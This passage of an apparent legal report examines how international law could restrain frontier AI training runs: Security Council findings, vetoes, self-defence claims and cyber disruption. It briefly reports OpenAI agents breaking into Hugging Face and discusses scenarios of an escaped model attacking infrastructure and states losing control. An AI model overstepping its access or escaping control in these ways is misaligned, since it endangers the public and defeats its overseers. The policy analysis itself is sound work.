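These incidents make a finding easier to defend, but they involved models that a company was testing, and they did far less damage than an epidemic or a war. A government like the one in Case 2 would say that they prove nothing about the run on its own territory. The enforcers would need evidence about this run, such as tests of an earlier version of the same model or a record of the developer ignoring dangerous results. If they knew only the amount of computation involved, the Council would be relying on a presumption like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. It probably could do so, given its wide discretion. The Council would then be imposing on everyone a presumption that the treaty applies only to its members.

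No court has a general power to review such a finding. The International Court of Justice could consider its validity if the question arose in a case, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, but it probably would not rule before the run finished. The main check is political. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes AI's implications for Article 39 as underdeveloped and recommends that members clarify them. It would be worth doing this before an emergency, because a government accused of hosting a dangerous run will otherwise say that the Council invented the standard for its case.

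### Rules for every state at once

The Council can act before any particular training run by imposing general obligations on all states. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it adopted Resolution 1373, which requires every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them shelter. Resolution 1540, of April 2004, requires every state to pass and enforce laws against private actors making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials, including at borders and on exports. Neither resolution targets one country or has an end date.

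An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require all states to forbid private training above a set amount of computation unless an international body had approved it, and to keep a register of large chip clusters. *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, proposes milder binding rules, under which developers would give notice of large training runs and prove that they can suspend a dangerous system. If the Council adopted rules like these under Chapter VII, no host state could object that it had not consented. Copying the wording of Resolution 1540 would still leave a gap, because its duty to legislate covers only people and companies acting without a state's lawful authority. The rules would therefore apply to the company in Case 2 but not to the defence ministry in Case 3.

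The objection is that the Council is supposed to deal with particular crises, not make general laws. Fifteen governments would be writing rules for more than 190, and five of the fifteen could each veto any rule they found inconvenient. Pakistan, a Council member in 2004, argued along these lines before Resolution 1540 was adopted, and India, which was not a member, warned that the Council was upsetting its balance with the General Assembly. The tribunal in *Tadić* lent them some support when it observed that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense.

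Defenders of the practice answer that Articles 39 and 41 do not limit the Council to threats from one identified country. Terrorist financing moves to whichever state has the weakest law, so only a rule for all states can deal with it, and the same is true of AI training. States have also largely accepted the two resolutions. The Council adopted both unanimously, with Pakistan voting for Resolution 1540, and most governments have changed their laws and reported on the changes.

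That answer is probably enough to make an AI rule lawful. But the two resolutions built on wide agreement, since hardly any government defended terrorist financing or wanted private groups to have nuclear weapons. By contrast, many governments are openly trying to attract large AI training. A rule with an expiry date and a high ceiling would face less resistance than a permanent one, and would look more like a response to a threat.

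### Acting through other states

The Council has no army. Article 43 provided for members to place forces at its disposal under special agreements, but in the late 1940s the permanent members could not agree on how large those forces should be or what each of them should contribute, and no state has ever concluded such an agreement. The Council instead authorises willing states to use force.

The model for authorising force is Resolution 678 of November 1990. Iraq had occupied Kuwait, and the Council authorised the states cooperating with Kuwait to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq withdrew by 15 January 1991. Diplomats understand that phrase to include war. Two states voted against and China abstained. The American-led coalition that drove Iraq out chose its own commanders and targets. A similar authorisation to stop a training run would cover anything from cutting a power line to an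 air strike, if necessary for the resolution's purpose. It would make the operation lawful under Article 2(4) but would not by itself keep the forces out of an armed conflict.

The disarmament of Iraq is the nearest the Council has come to dismantling a technology programme. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms in April 1991, required Iraq to let inspectors find and destroy its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with its nuclear work. In 1996 the inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, a biological weapons plant that Iraq had described as a producer of animal feed. An AI data centre raises the same problem of telling a civilian use from a forbidden one. The inspectors in Iraq could solve it because they had years to work and Iraq had just lost a war.

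Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspections, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed it for four days without a new resolution. They argued that the ceasefire had only suspended Resolution 678's permission to use force, and that Iraq's serious breach of the ceasefire terms had revived it. They could point to a resolution from the previous month that condemned Iraq's "flagrant violation", and to the Secretary-General's statement in January 1993 that Resolution 678 covered similar air raids. Russia and China replied that only the Council could decide how to respond to a breach. Several members had said the same earlier in 1998, when they voted to warn Iraq of the "severest consequences".

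The objectors had the better argument. The Council gave the permission in order to free Kuwait, and it had kept enforcement of the ceasefire on its own agenda. If any state could revive an old authorisation by declaring a breach, permanent members could no longer use their veto to block force once a first resolution had passed, and they would become more reluctant to pass one. The same dispute arose on a larger scale over the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An AI resolution would leave states little authority to revive if it authorised force only against a specified site, until a set date, and after the Council itself had found non-compliance.

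### Letting a technical body decide

A vote of fifteen governments is a poor way to determine whether a cluster has crossed a computation limit. The Council could give that job to experts, and it has come close to doing so by making terms set by technical bodies binding. In 2006, it expressly made mandatory a suspension that the IAEA had already requested of Iran. In September 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Resolution 2118 required Syria to follow a destruction plan that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons had just approved.

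It is less certain how far the Council can delegate these powers. In 2007, in a case about NATO-led troops in Kosovo, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Council may delegate its security powers within defined limits, provided it keeps ultimate authority and control. The power to find a threat to the peace is the hardest to delegate, because the Charter assigns it to the Council and member states agreed to obey the Council's decisions, not those of an agency it chooses. A safer design would have the Council find in advance that any unapproved training run above a stated size threatens the peace, and order host states to suspend such a run as soon as the technical body certifies that it exists. The body would then decide a question of fact, and the Council could overrule it.

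Sanctions could follow automatically. When the Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it lifted its earlier sanctions but provided that they would return 30 days after any state in the deal complained of a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Because the sanctions would return without a vote, a permanent member friendly to Iran could not veto them, and any permanent member could veto a resolution to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025. According to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), Russia and China deny that the three had the right to do so and still regard the sanctions as terminated. An automatic trigger can therefore avoid a veto, but great powers may still refuse to cooperate with the sanctions.

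Letting a technical body start a military attack would be much more doubtful. Resolution 678 made force depend on a later event, but the Council knew which country it was dealing with and what that country had done. If the Council gave standing permission to attack any future site, nobody would have considered whether milder measures would be enough in that case, as Article 42 requires. The technical body could more reasonably certify that a run was continuing, as one condition of a later vote on force.

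### The veto and the weaker alternatives

A decision under Chapter VII needs nine votes and fails if any permanent member votes against it, though an abstention does not block it. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore veto a halt to a training run on its own soil, or one by an ally or by one of its own companies abroad. The largest site in operation, New Carlisle, is in the United States, which is a permanent member.

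Members have vetoed much milder resolutions. In December 2021 Russia blocked one that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's work on conflict. The veto can also undo enforcement the Council has already agreed to, because panels that monitor sanctions usually need periodic renewal. Russia ended the panel on North Korea this way in 2024. In a British statement to the Council, *Russia's veto of the Panel of Experts was a calculated move*, Young counts about 80 North Korean ballistic missile launches in the two years that followed. A group of states now monitors the sanctions on North Korea from outside the UN. The National reports that in 2026 Russia and China also blocked renewal of the panel on Iran, and that the United States began to seek an independent replacement. An AI resolution would be harder to undo if its inspectors kept their mandate until the Council voted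 to end it.

The veto does not rule out action in every case. If a company were in a small country without a powerful ally, there might be no permanent member willing to defend it. The draft treaty also assumes that the United States and China would lead the enforcement. If both had agreed to such a treaty, neither would have much reason to veto its enforcement against a third country.

If the Council is blocked, the General Assembly can meet within 24 hours under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution and recommend collective measures. In May 1951, during the Korean War, it recommended an embargo on arms, petroleum and other strategic goods to China and North Korea, which is a fair model for an embargo on chips. But members can ignore a recommendation, and the International Court of Justice indicated in 1962 that only the Council can require coercive action. The measures the Assembly can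 recommend under the 1950 resolution include armed force, but only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and an unfinished training run is neither. Most lawyers also doubt that an Assembly vote can legalise a use of force that would otherwise violate the Charter. A vote against a run could still influence host governments and investors.

Regional organisations can settle disputes and put pressure on their members, but they need the Council's authorisation under Article 53 for enforcement action. States have sometimes tried to get round this. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States justified its naval blockade partly by a resolution of the Organization of American States. It argued that the blockade was not "enforcement action", because the organisation had only recommended it, and that the Council had not disapproved. In 1990 West African states sent troops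 to Liberia without asking the Council, which later commended their efforts. Neither example is a strong precedent for a regional AI body. If the Council's failure to object counted as authorisation, a permanent member could authorise its own operation by vetoing any criticism of it. If approval could come afterwards, troops would have to cross the border without knowing whether the Council would give it.

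### What governments have told the Council

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, when Britain had the presidency, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*. Speakers at the early meetings mostly discussed AI in weapons, disinformation and peacekeeping. At the second meeting, Secretary-General Guterres warned that AI was outpacing governments' ability to govern it (*Secretary-General Tells Security Council That 'AI' Must Never Equal 'Advancing Inequality'*).

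South Korea hosted a third debate in September 2025. China asked for a consensus on global governance, and Poland suggested that the Council take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. The American delegate rejected any centralised control by international bodies and described "so-called 'existential risks'" as a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. That December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement recalling the Council's primary responsibility for peace. The statement took no position on governing AI. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, attributes this to disagreement over whether the Council should have any role in it.

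On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The power to convene states would not let it give them orders. According to enikos.gr's *AI*, the statement does not ask for a pause, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer a body like the IAEA. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed, but three elected members did (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia), so the call began with three of the nine votes a resolution needs.

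Two days later, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat". He wanted governments to license frontier AI, and developers to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. He also asked for compulsory incident reports and liability insurance, backed by international agreements (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Of these proposals, the duty to prove safety before training is the closest to a limit that enforcers could apply to an unapproved training run.

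The company heads asked for less. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted accountable governments to write standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, along with common testing standards, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to a summary of his speech in Hürriyet Daily News (2026). However, Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026) reports that he also argued that misuse and loss of control were grave enough for the Security Council and should not be left to economic or technology ministries. A government seeking a finding under Article 39 could quote that argument, but none of the three asked the Council to make such a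 finding or order a halt.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control superintelligence, the word that President Trump had adopted for AI in general the day before. Kratsios saw no reason to pause development (News, *'US totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026) and told other governments to regulate at home. Russia also wanted each state to decide its own controls, and insisted on consensus in any international dialogue, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua (*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). France wanted common rules within the UN and stronger oversight. Britain said that governments had to ensure safety and could not leave it to companies.

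China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. Fu also accused certain major powers of using monopoly to preserve their technological lead, CNews reported in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). So China is more open than the United States to international rules, but it has not offered to let the Council stop a Chinese training run. At least two permanent members, the United States and Russia, would probably veto a general ceiling today.

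The Council has adopted nothing on frontier training since then. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington on 24 September. Before they met, their governments had been considering a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In October the Council unanimously passed Resolution 2832, on digital technology and the abuse of children in armed conflict. At a debate that Latvia convened on 24 November, Guterres told members they had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, as Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) reports.

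The General Assembly has moved towards spreading AI more widely. In November one of its committees approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. CNews reports that the draft excludes military uses, calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes a monopoly by a few companies and states. Many of the governments that voted for the draft would want to know who could still train large models before they supported a ceiling.

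## Self-defence: whether training an AI system can count as an armed attack

When the host state refuses consent and a veto blocks the Security Council, self-defence is the only ground left for using force. It is also the quickest, because a government can invoke it without anyone's approval. But Article 51 requires an armed attack, so a state that bombs a data centre in self-defence has to connect the training run to an armed attack.

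The law sets four conditions:

- An armed attack. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that "scale and effects" separate an armed attack from lesser force. What matters is the consequences, and neither the type of weapon nor the attacker's intention decides the question, according to International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026).
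- Necessity. Peaceful means must have failed or be plainly useless.
- Proportionality. The state may use as much force as it needs to stop the attack, and no more.
- A report. The state must inform the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The report has to contain a compelling legal justification, as Carnegie Endowment's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026) points out.

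Arguments for striking an AI project tend to blur different claims about when a state may use force in self-defence. Everyone accepts that a state may answer an attack that is under way. Many governments also accept anticipatory self-defence, or acting just before an imminent attack. They usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. British forces crossed the border and destroyed it in 1837. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Senaratne and Mahingoda's *Critical Analysis of the Eroding Threshold* notes that the International Court of Justice has never explicitly endorsed anticipatory self-defence.

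Preventive self-defence goes much further. It would let a state destroy a capability that another state might use one day, before anyone is preparing an attack. Most states and experts reject it, and the US government has never adopted it as a legal position, according to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026). (The American security strategy of 2002 did claim a right to act against emerging threats. But when the United States invaded Iraq the next year, its formal justification was that Iraq had breached Security Council resolutions.)

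A training run produces a capability, so using force to stop one looks like preventive self-defence. Supporters of such strikes have to explain why they are anticipatory instead.

### The argument for acting before the system exists

Article XII(1) of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues attempts this in a few lines. It reasons that the threat is so large and so fast that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

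1. The project will probably produce a system that can destroy other states or dominate them completely, whether or not its makers want that.
2. Once the system exists, nobody will be able to stop it. It could defeat any defence, and its owners could copy it anywhere.
3. A right of self-defence that begins only when defence has become impossible is worthless. An attack is therefore imminent at the last moment when the victim can still prevent it, which in this case comes before training ends.

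The draft's commentary offers little legal support for these steps. It calls states protecting their own security "a reality regardless of precedent" and cites Chapter VII of the Charter, which gives individual states no powers. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a moral argument instead, that saving the human race should justify limited military action if any cause could.

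A better-known version comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project, with cyberattacks or even bombs, rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent supremacy. Because the rival could make the same threat, both would hold back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

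Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their own successors. They argue that the first state to achieve this might gain a large enough lead to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. The leading state might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies too. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such threats are self-defence, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and "can be considered an act of war".

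Most of this is a forecast of how states will behave. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney separates the prediction that rivals will prevent a race to superintelligence from the recommendation that they should. He gives the prediction about a 25% chance, based on a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that China would then seriously disrupt American projects, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25). Even if the prediction were certain, that would not make an attack legal, and "act of war" is not one of the Charter's categories.

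Hendrycks and Khoja partly concede this when they say that norms will adapt to strategic realities, as they did to nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that people currently see AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. These attitudes are also fairly good evidence of what customary law now allows.

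### An attack that nobody intends

Other countries fear a nuclear programme because of what the government behind it might decide to do, but the draft treaty is aimed more at the risk that developers who mean no harm will lose control of their own system. It is not obvious that such an accident could be an armed attack.

Training an AI system could possibly count as an armed attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, Buchan (2026) studied a related problem, in which a state deploys an AI system that causes unintended damage. Buchan argues that a state can break Article 2(4) without intending to use force, though most writers think intent is required. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because of an outdated map, China called the bombing a blatant breach of international law "whether deliberate or not". Governments' recent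 statements on cyber operations also focus on effects, and none requires intent.

Buchan would hold a state responsible for the forcible effects of an operation if a reasonable state in its position would have expected them. This test excludes freak accidents, but it covers a state that releases a system without being reasonably confident about how it will behave, even if the system develops an ability to attack that nobody programmed. Buchan thought current technology could not yet develop such an ability. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came fairly close, although a company was running them and the harm was limited.

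Katie Johnston takes a similar view of armed attack, the graver category, in her article on its threshold, part of International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). She finds that the definition of an armed attack does not require fault or intention, so it does not matter whether a human or a machine started the violence, or whether either was mistaken.

The International Court of Justice has been less clear. In 2003 it rejected the United States' claim that its navy had acted in self-defence when it destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, after a missile and mines had hit ships there. One reason was that the United States had not shown that Iran had aimed specifically at American vessels. Some lawyers take this to mean that an armed attack requires hostile intent.

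Even if Buchan and Johnston are right, an armed attack still requires force, and a training run involves none. Buchan argues that a state does not use force merely by sending troops across a border if they harm nobody (some lawyers disagree), or by planting software with attack capabilities in another country's computers. A computation that never leaves its own building is much further from force than either. The legal scholars Corn and Jensen also think AI research is very unlikely to be an armed attack. Lubin (2025) argues in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* that the law has a wider defect, because it covers how wars are started and fought but neglects the peacetime development of the technology that will shape them.

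Supporters of a strike can accept all this and argue that the attack lies in the future. They must then identify the future attacker. If they fear that a government will use superintelligence to subdue its rivals, that government is the attacker, but only once it decides to attack, which is a separate act from acquiring the means. Much of what people call dominance would not be an armed attack. A country that overtook all others in science and industry would not have used force against them, and in Buchan's view even a cyber operation that crashes another state's stock market falls outside Article 2(4).

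If states fear a loss of control, the attacker would be an AI system that does not exist yet, acting against the wishes of its developers, who would probably be among its victims. Buchan's foreseeability test might make the developers' state responsible for the harm after it happened, but the test cannot show that the harm is imminent. Lawyers also dispute whether states can use force in self-defence against private actors, such as a company developing AI.

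### Imminence as the last chance

The idea that imminence depends on the last chance to act has support. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, proposed judging imminence by several factors together, including how probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the victim is likely to get another opportunity to prevent it. The American and British governments have endorsed versions of this approach. Bethlehem was writing about armed groups such as terrorist organisations, which may strike with little warning.

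Advocates of pre-emption likewise argue that waiting until a hostile state has nuclear weapons could make the right to act meaningless, according to Senaratne and Mahingoda, who oppose the trend towards pre-emption. This reasoning fits AI even better, because a finished model is far easier to copy than a warhead.

But a last-chance test applies only when a state already expects an attack, and it determines how long that state can wait before using force. There is a last chance to stop any weapon before it is finished. If that were enough to justify force, any state could lawfully bomb a rival's arms factory the day before the first delivery.

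Timing is also a problem. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. It would also leave time for sanctions, inspections and a Security Council debate, so the *Caroline* formula would rule out force. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, thinks the process could take days or weeks, in which case rivals might not notice until it was over. Wildeford and Delaney add that AI capabilities rise gradually, with no equivalent of a missile launch, and that people may recognise the last chance to act only after missing it.

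The argument also justifies too much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are already planning for automated research. If such plans make an armed attack imminent, China or Russia could lawfully bomb American data centres today. Few of the argument's American supporters would accept that. An unlawful strike would very probably be an armed attack itself, which would give the target country the right of self-defence.

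### What the attacking state would have to prove

A state that uses force must justify it, as the Carnegie Endowment paper stresses, and the standard of proof is high. In the oil platforms case, the Court found the evidence that Iran had laid one of the mines insufficient because it was highly suggestive but not conclusive.

A state that attacked an AI project in self-defence would have to prove what the training run was going to produce and what would then happen, and it could not prove either by counting chips. The draft treaty presumes that an unauthorised run is aimed at superintelligence, but the attacking state cannot rely on that presumption in place of proof against a state that is not party to the treaty.

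Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to make governments act. Their view is reasonable in terms of expected harm, since a 10% chance of killing eight billion people equals 800 million expected deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. But expected harm is not the legal test for self-defence. If it were, a state could make up for almost any weakness in its evidence by predicting a larger disaster. Bethlehem's factors include the scale of harm alongside its probability, not as a substitute for it.

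The Iraq war shows why confident predictions of a threat call for caution. In 2003 the American government insisted that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons, but its own inspectors found none after the invasion. Iraq had at least possessed and used chemical weapons before, whereas nobody has ever built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about whether a given training run could produce one.

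### Osirak, Syria and Iran

States have heard the last-chance argument about nuclear reactors for more than forty years. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq intended to use the reactor to make bombs. It also said that the reactor would start up within months and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive fallout over the city, which gave the argument an unusually definite deadline.

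The Security Council rejected Israel's claim that its 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor was self-defence. In Resolution 487, adopted unanimously, the Council strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour. Just Security quotes its position that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another is not in itself a sufficient basis for defensive force. Nearly the same argument would apply to a strike on a data centre.

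Israel bombed another site, Al-Kibar in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The IAEA later concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor. Hardly any governments protested this time, but the lack of protest is weak evidence that the law had changed. Israel gave no legal justification at the time and did not admit the attack until 2018, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Syria denied having a reactor and had its own reasons to keep the discussion short.

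Israel openly attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later. Israel told the Security Council that Iran had enriched uranium beyond any civilian need, obstructed inspectors and drawn up plans for warheads, as Völkerrechtsblog reports. But the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was actively producing nuclear weapons, according to Senaratne and Mahingoda. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the strikes manifest violations of the UN Charter, because no Iranian attack was under way or imminent.

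Some lawyers were more sympathetic. In Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen recall that in June 2025 they thought Israel was already defending itself in a continuing war, because Iran was so deeply involved in attacks by the armed groups it supported. They did not consider an Iranian attack imminent. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, was open to treating the operation as anticipatory self-defence.

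On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. Israel announced a "preemptive strike" (Just Security, *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*, 2026). In its letter to the UN Security Council, the United States claimed both national self-defence and the collective self-defence of Israel (McBrien, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on ‘Operation Epic Fury’ to UNSC*, 2026). In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, described the war as only the latest round of a conflict already under way (statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). He cited attacks by Iranian-backed groups, Iran's missile strikes on Israel in 2024 and its pursuit of nuclear weapons (The Algemeiner, *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades*, 2026).

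That defence is weak. A reply on Just Security objects that the United States still had not identified an armed attack by Iran. A continuing conflict means that the laws of war apply, but it does not permit either side to resume fighting after a ceasefire. Necessity is just as doubtful. Shortly before the war, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Iran was not then enriching uranium, and the Omani mediators expected talks to continue the following week. Shany and Cohen, who had partly defended the 2025 operation, found the new one harder to justify because the earlier strikes had set the nuclear programme back.

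Governments reacted more mildly than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours. Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand shared its political aims but declined to say whether it was legal. Belgium's foreign minister said it did not comply with the rules but was justified for global security. Spain and Italy rejected its legality, China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

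### Whether the law has moved

The law on self-defence has probably not moved far. The United States and Israel argued within the existing rule, saying that an attack was continuing or imminent, rather than claiming a general right to destroy dangerous technology. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to the rule's exceptions, whether or not the defence succeeds. Sympathetic governments mostly avoided calling the 2026 war lawful, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 member states, has long opposed any wider reading of Article 51. But a rule weakens when powerful states repeatedly break it with few consequences. If the next few strikes of this kind meet the same response, this conclusion may need revising.

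Shany and Cohen suspect that governments are returning to older ideas. Some seem to treat an attack as illegal but legitimate, as many did when NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999. Others may be reviving self-preservation, a nineteenth-century doctrine that put a state's survival above its legal obligations. Self-preservation suits the argument about superintelligence better than Article 51 does, because it requires no armed attack. Its defenders can cite the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake. But the judges were discussing a state already acting in self-defence, so the opinion does not remove the need for an armed attack.

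Shany and Cohen themselves regard reviving self-preservation as highly problematic, because any state could abuse it. Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026), a reply to their article, says that the 2026 attack was a war of aggression and that a consensus of experts agrees. In a race for superintelligence, each side could sincerely see the other's data centres as a threat to its existence, so abuse would not require bad faith.

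An AI treaty could not settle for every state whether training an AI system can count as an armed attack. Under the Vienna Convention, later agreement among a treaty's parties can guide how that treaty is interpreted, but the parties to the UN Charter are all UN members. If nearly all of them joined a treaty containing Article XII(1), that would be serious evidence of a new understanding of self-defence, but if only forty joined, the other members could ignore it.

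### A government's own project

In Case 3, a defence ministry is hiding a forbidden training run, so the conduct is clearly the state's own. Article 51 still does not permit a strike on these facts. The enforcers can prove a breach and concealment, which are good reasons for suspicion, but they cannot show that anyone is about to be attacked. They also have some weeks to demand an inspection and go to the Security Council, so force is not yet necessary.

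Suppose that an official then defects with documents. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation, partly because foreign intelligence services may struggle to see inside military sites. The documents include orders to use the finished model to disable a neighbour's nuclear forces and power grid, and test results suggesting that an earlier version could already do much of this. The government refuses to admit inspectors, and a permanent member vetoes action by the Security Council. The neighbour now has a respectable case for anticipatory self-defence, because it knows the attacker, the plan and the approximate date. Governments that reject anticipatory self-defence would still object. On a strict reading of the *Caroline* formula, the neighbour might have to wait until the training run was nearly finished.

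Other states could help only if the neighbour asked them to, since the Court held in *Nicaragua* that collective self-defence requires a request from the victim. The international AI body could supply evidence, but it is not a state and has no right of self-defence, so its members would have to act in their own names. They could also use only the force needed to stop the run. If cutting the site's electricity would stop it in time, they could not also bomb the ministry.

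Suppose they do nothing, and the model escapes and starts shutting down hospitals and power stations abroad. If enough people die, an armed attack is probably under way, and on Buchan's reasoning the ministry's state could be responsible even though it did not intend the harm. The right of self-defence is clearest at that point, but destroying the data centre may achieve very little, because copies of the model could be running anywhere, including in the defending state.

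## Measures short of force: sanctions, countermeasures and cyber disruption

Enforcers may not use force without consent, a Security Council mandate or a case for self-defence. What they can do instead depends on what counts as force. A missile strike clearly counts, but a computer operation that stops a data centre without damaging anything in it is a much less clear case.

### Where force begins

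The International Court of Justice used "scale and effects" only to identify armed attacks. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, extended the test to uses of force more broadly. Under its rule, a cyber operation is a use of force when its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. The manual followed hostile operations in 2007, most launched from Russian territory, that hit networks across Estonia. NATO's lawyers had no ready view of what the law allowed in response. A NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn convened a group of experts, who published the manual in 2013 and a longer edition in 2017.

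The manual is not legally binding, and most governments have not explained where they draw the line. Most of those that have follow some version of the manual's approach, as Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, shows in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium*.

The experts agreed that any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is a use of force, though they acknowledged that the law has no well-defined threshold, according to a passage quoted by SecurityWeek. For operations that do neither, they listed factors for governments to weigh, including how severe the effects are, how quickly and directly they follow, how deeply the operation intrudes, whether it has a military character and what kind of target it hits. Norway has said that digital sabotage of a power grid could be a use of force if it severely disrupts the state. France also does not rule out force without physical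 effects, and one of its examples is breaking into military systems to weaken the country's defences.

The best-known test of these ideas is Stuxnet, the malicious software discovered in 2010 that reportedly came from the United States and Israel. It damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts unanimously considered it an act of force but disagreed about whether it was grave enough to be an armed attack. However, no state had publicly called Stuxnet a use of force by the time the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* appeared in 2024.

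The experts were surely right that this was a use of force, since physically smashing 1,000 centrifuges would have been one. Governments' silence mainly shows that they prefer not to commit themselves. The disagreement over whether it was also an armed attack matters more, because that classification determines whether the victim may respond with force. Most states reserve that right for the gravest uses of force, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force triggers it. On the American view, a state that destroyed chips remotely would expose itself to a lawful military response.

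An operation that ruined the 150,000 chips in the test cases would be force, whatever the method, but one that suspended the run for two weeks and left the hardware working probably would not be. Cutting the electricity to a whole district is harder to classify. In *Scenario 03*, a worked example about a power grid by the CCDCOE, a research centre in Tallinn, the lack of destructive effects counts strongly against calling the operation an armed attack, though it could still be found to be force.

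### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

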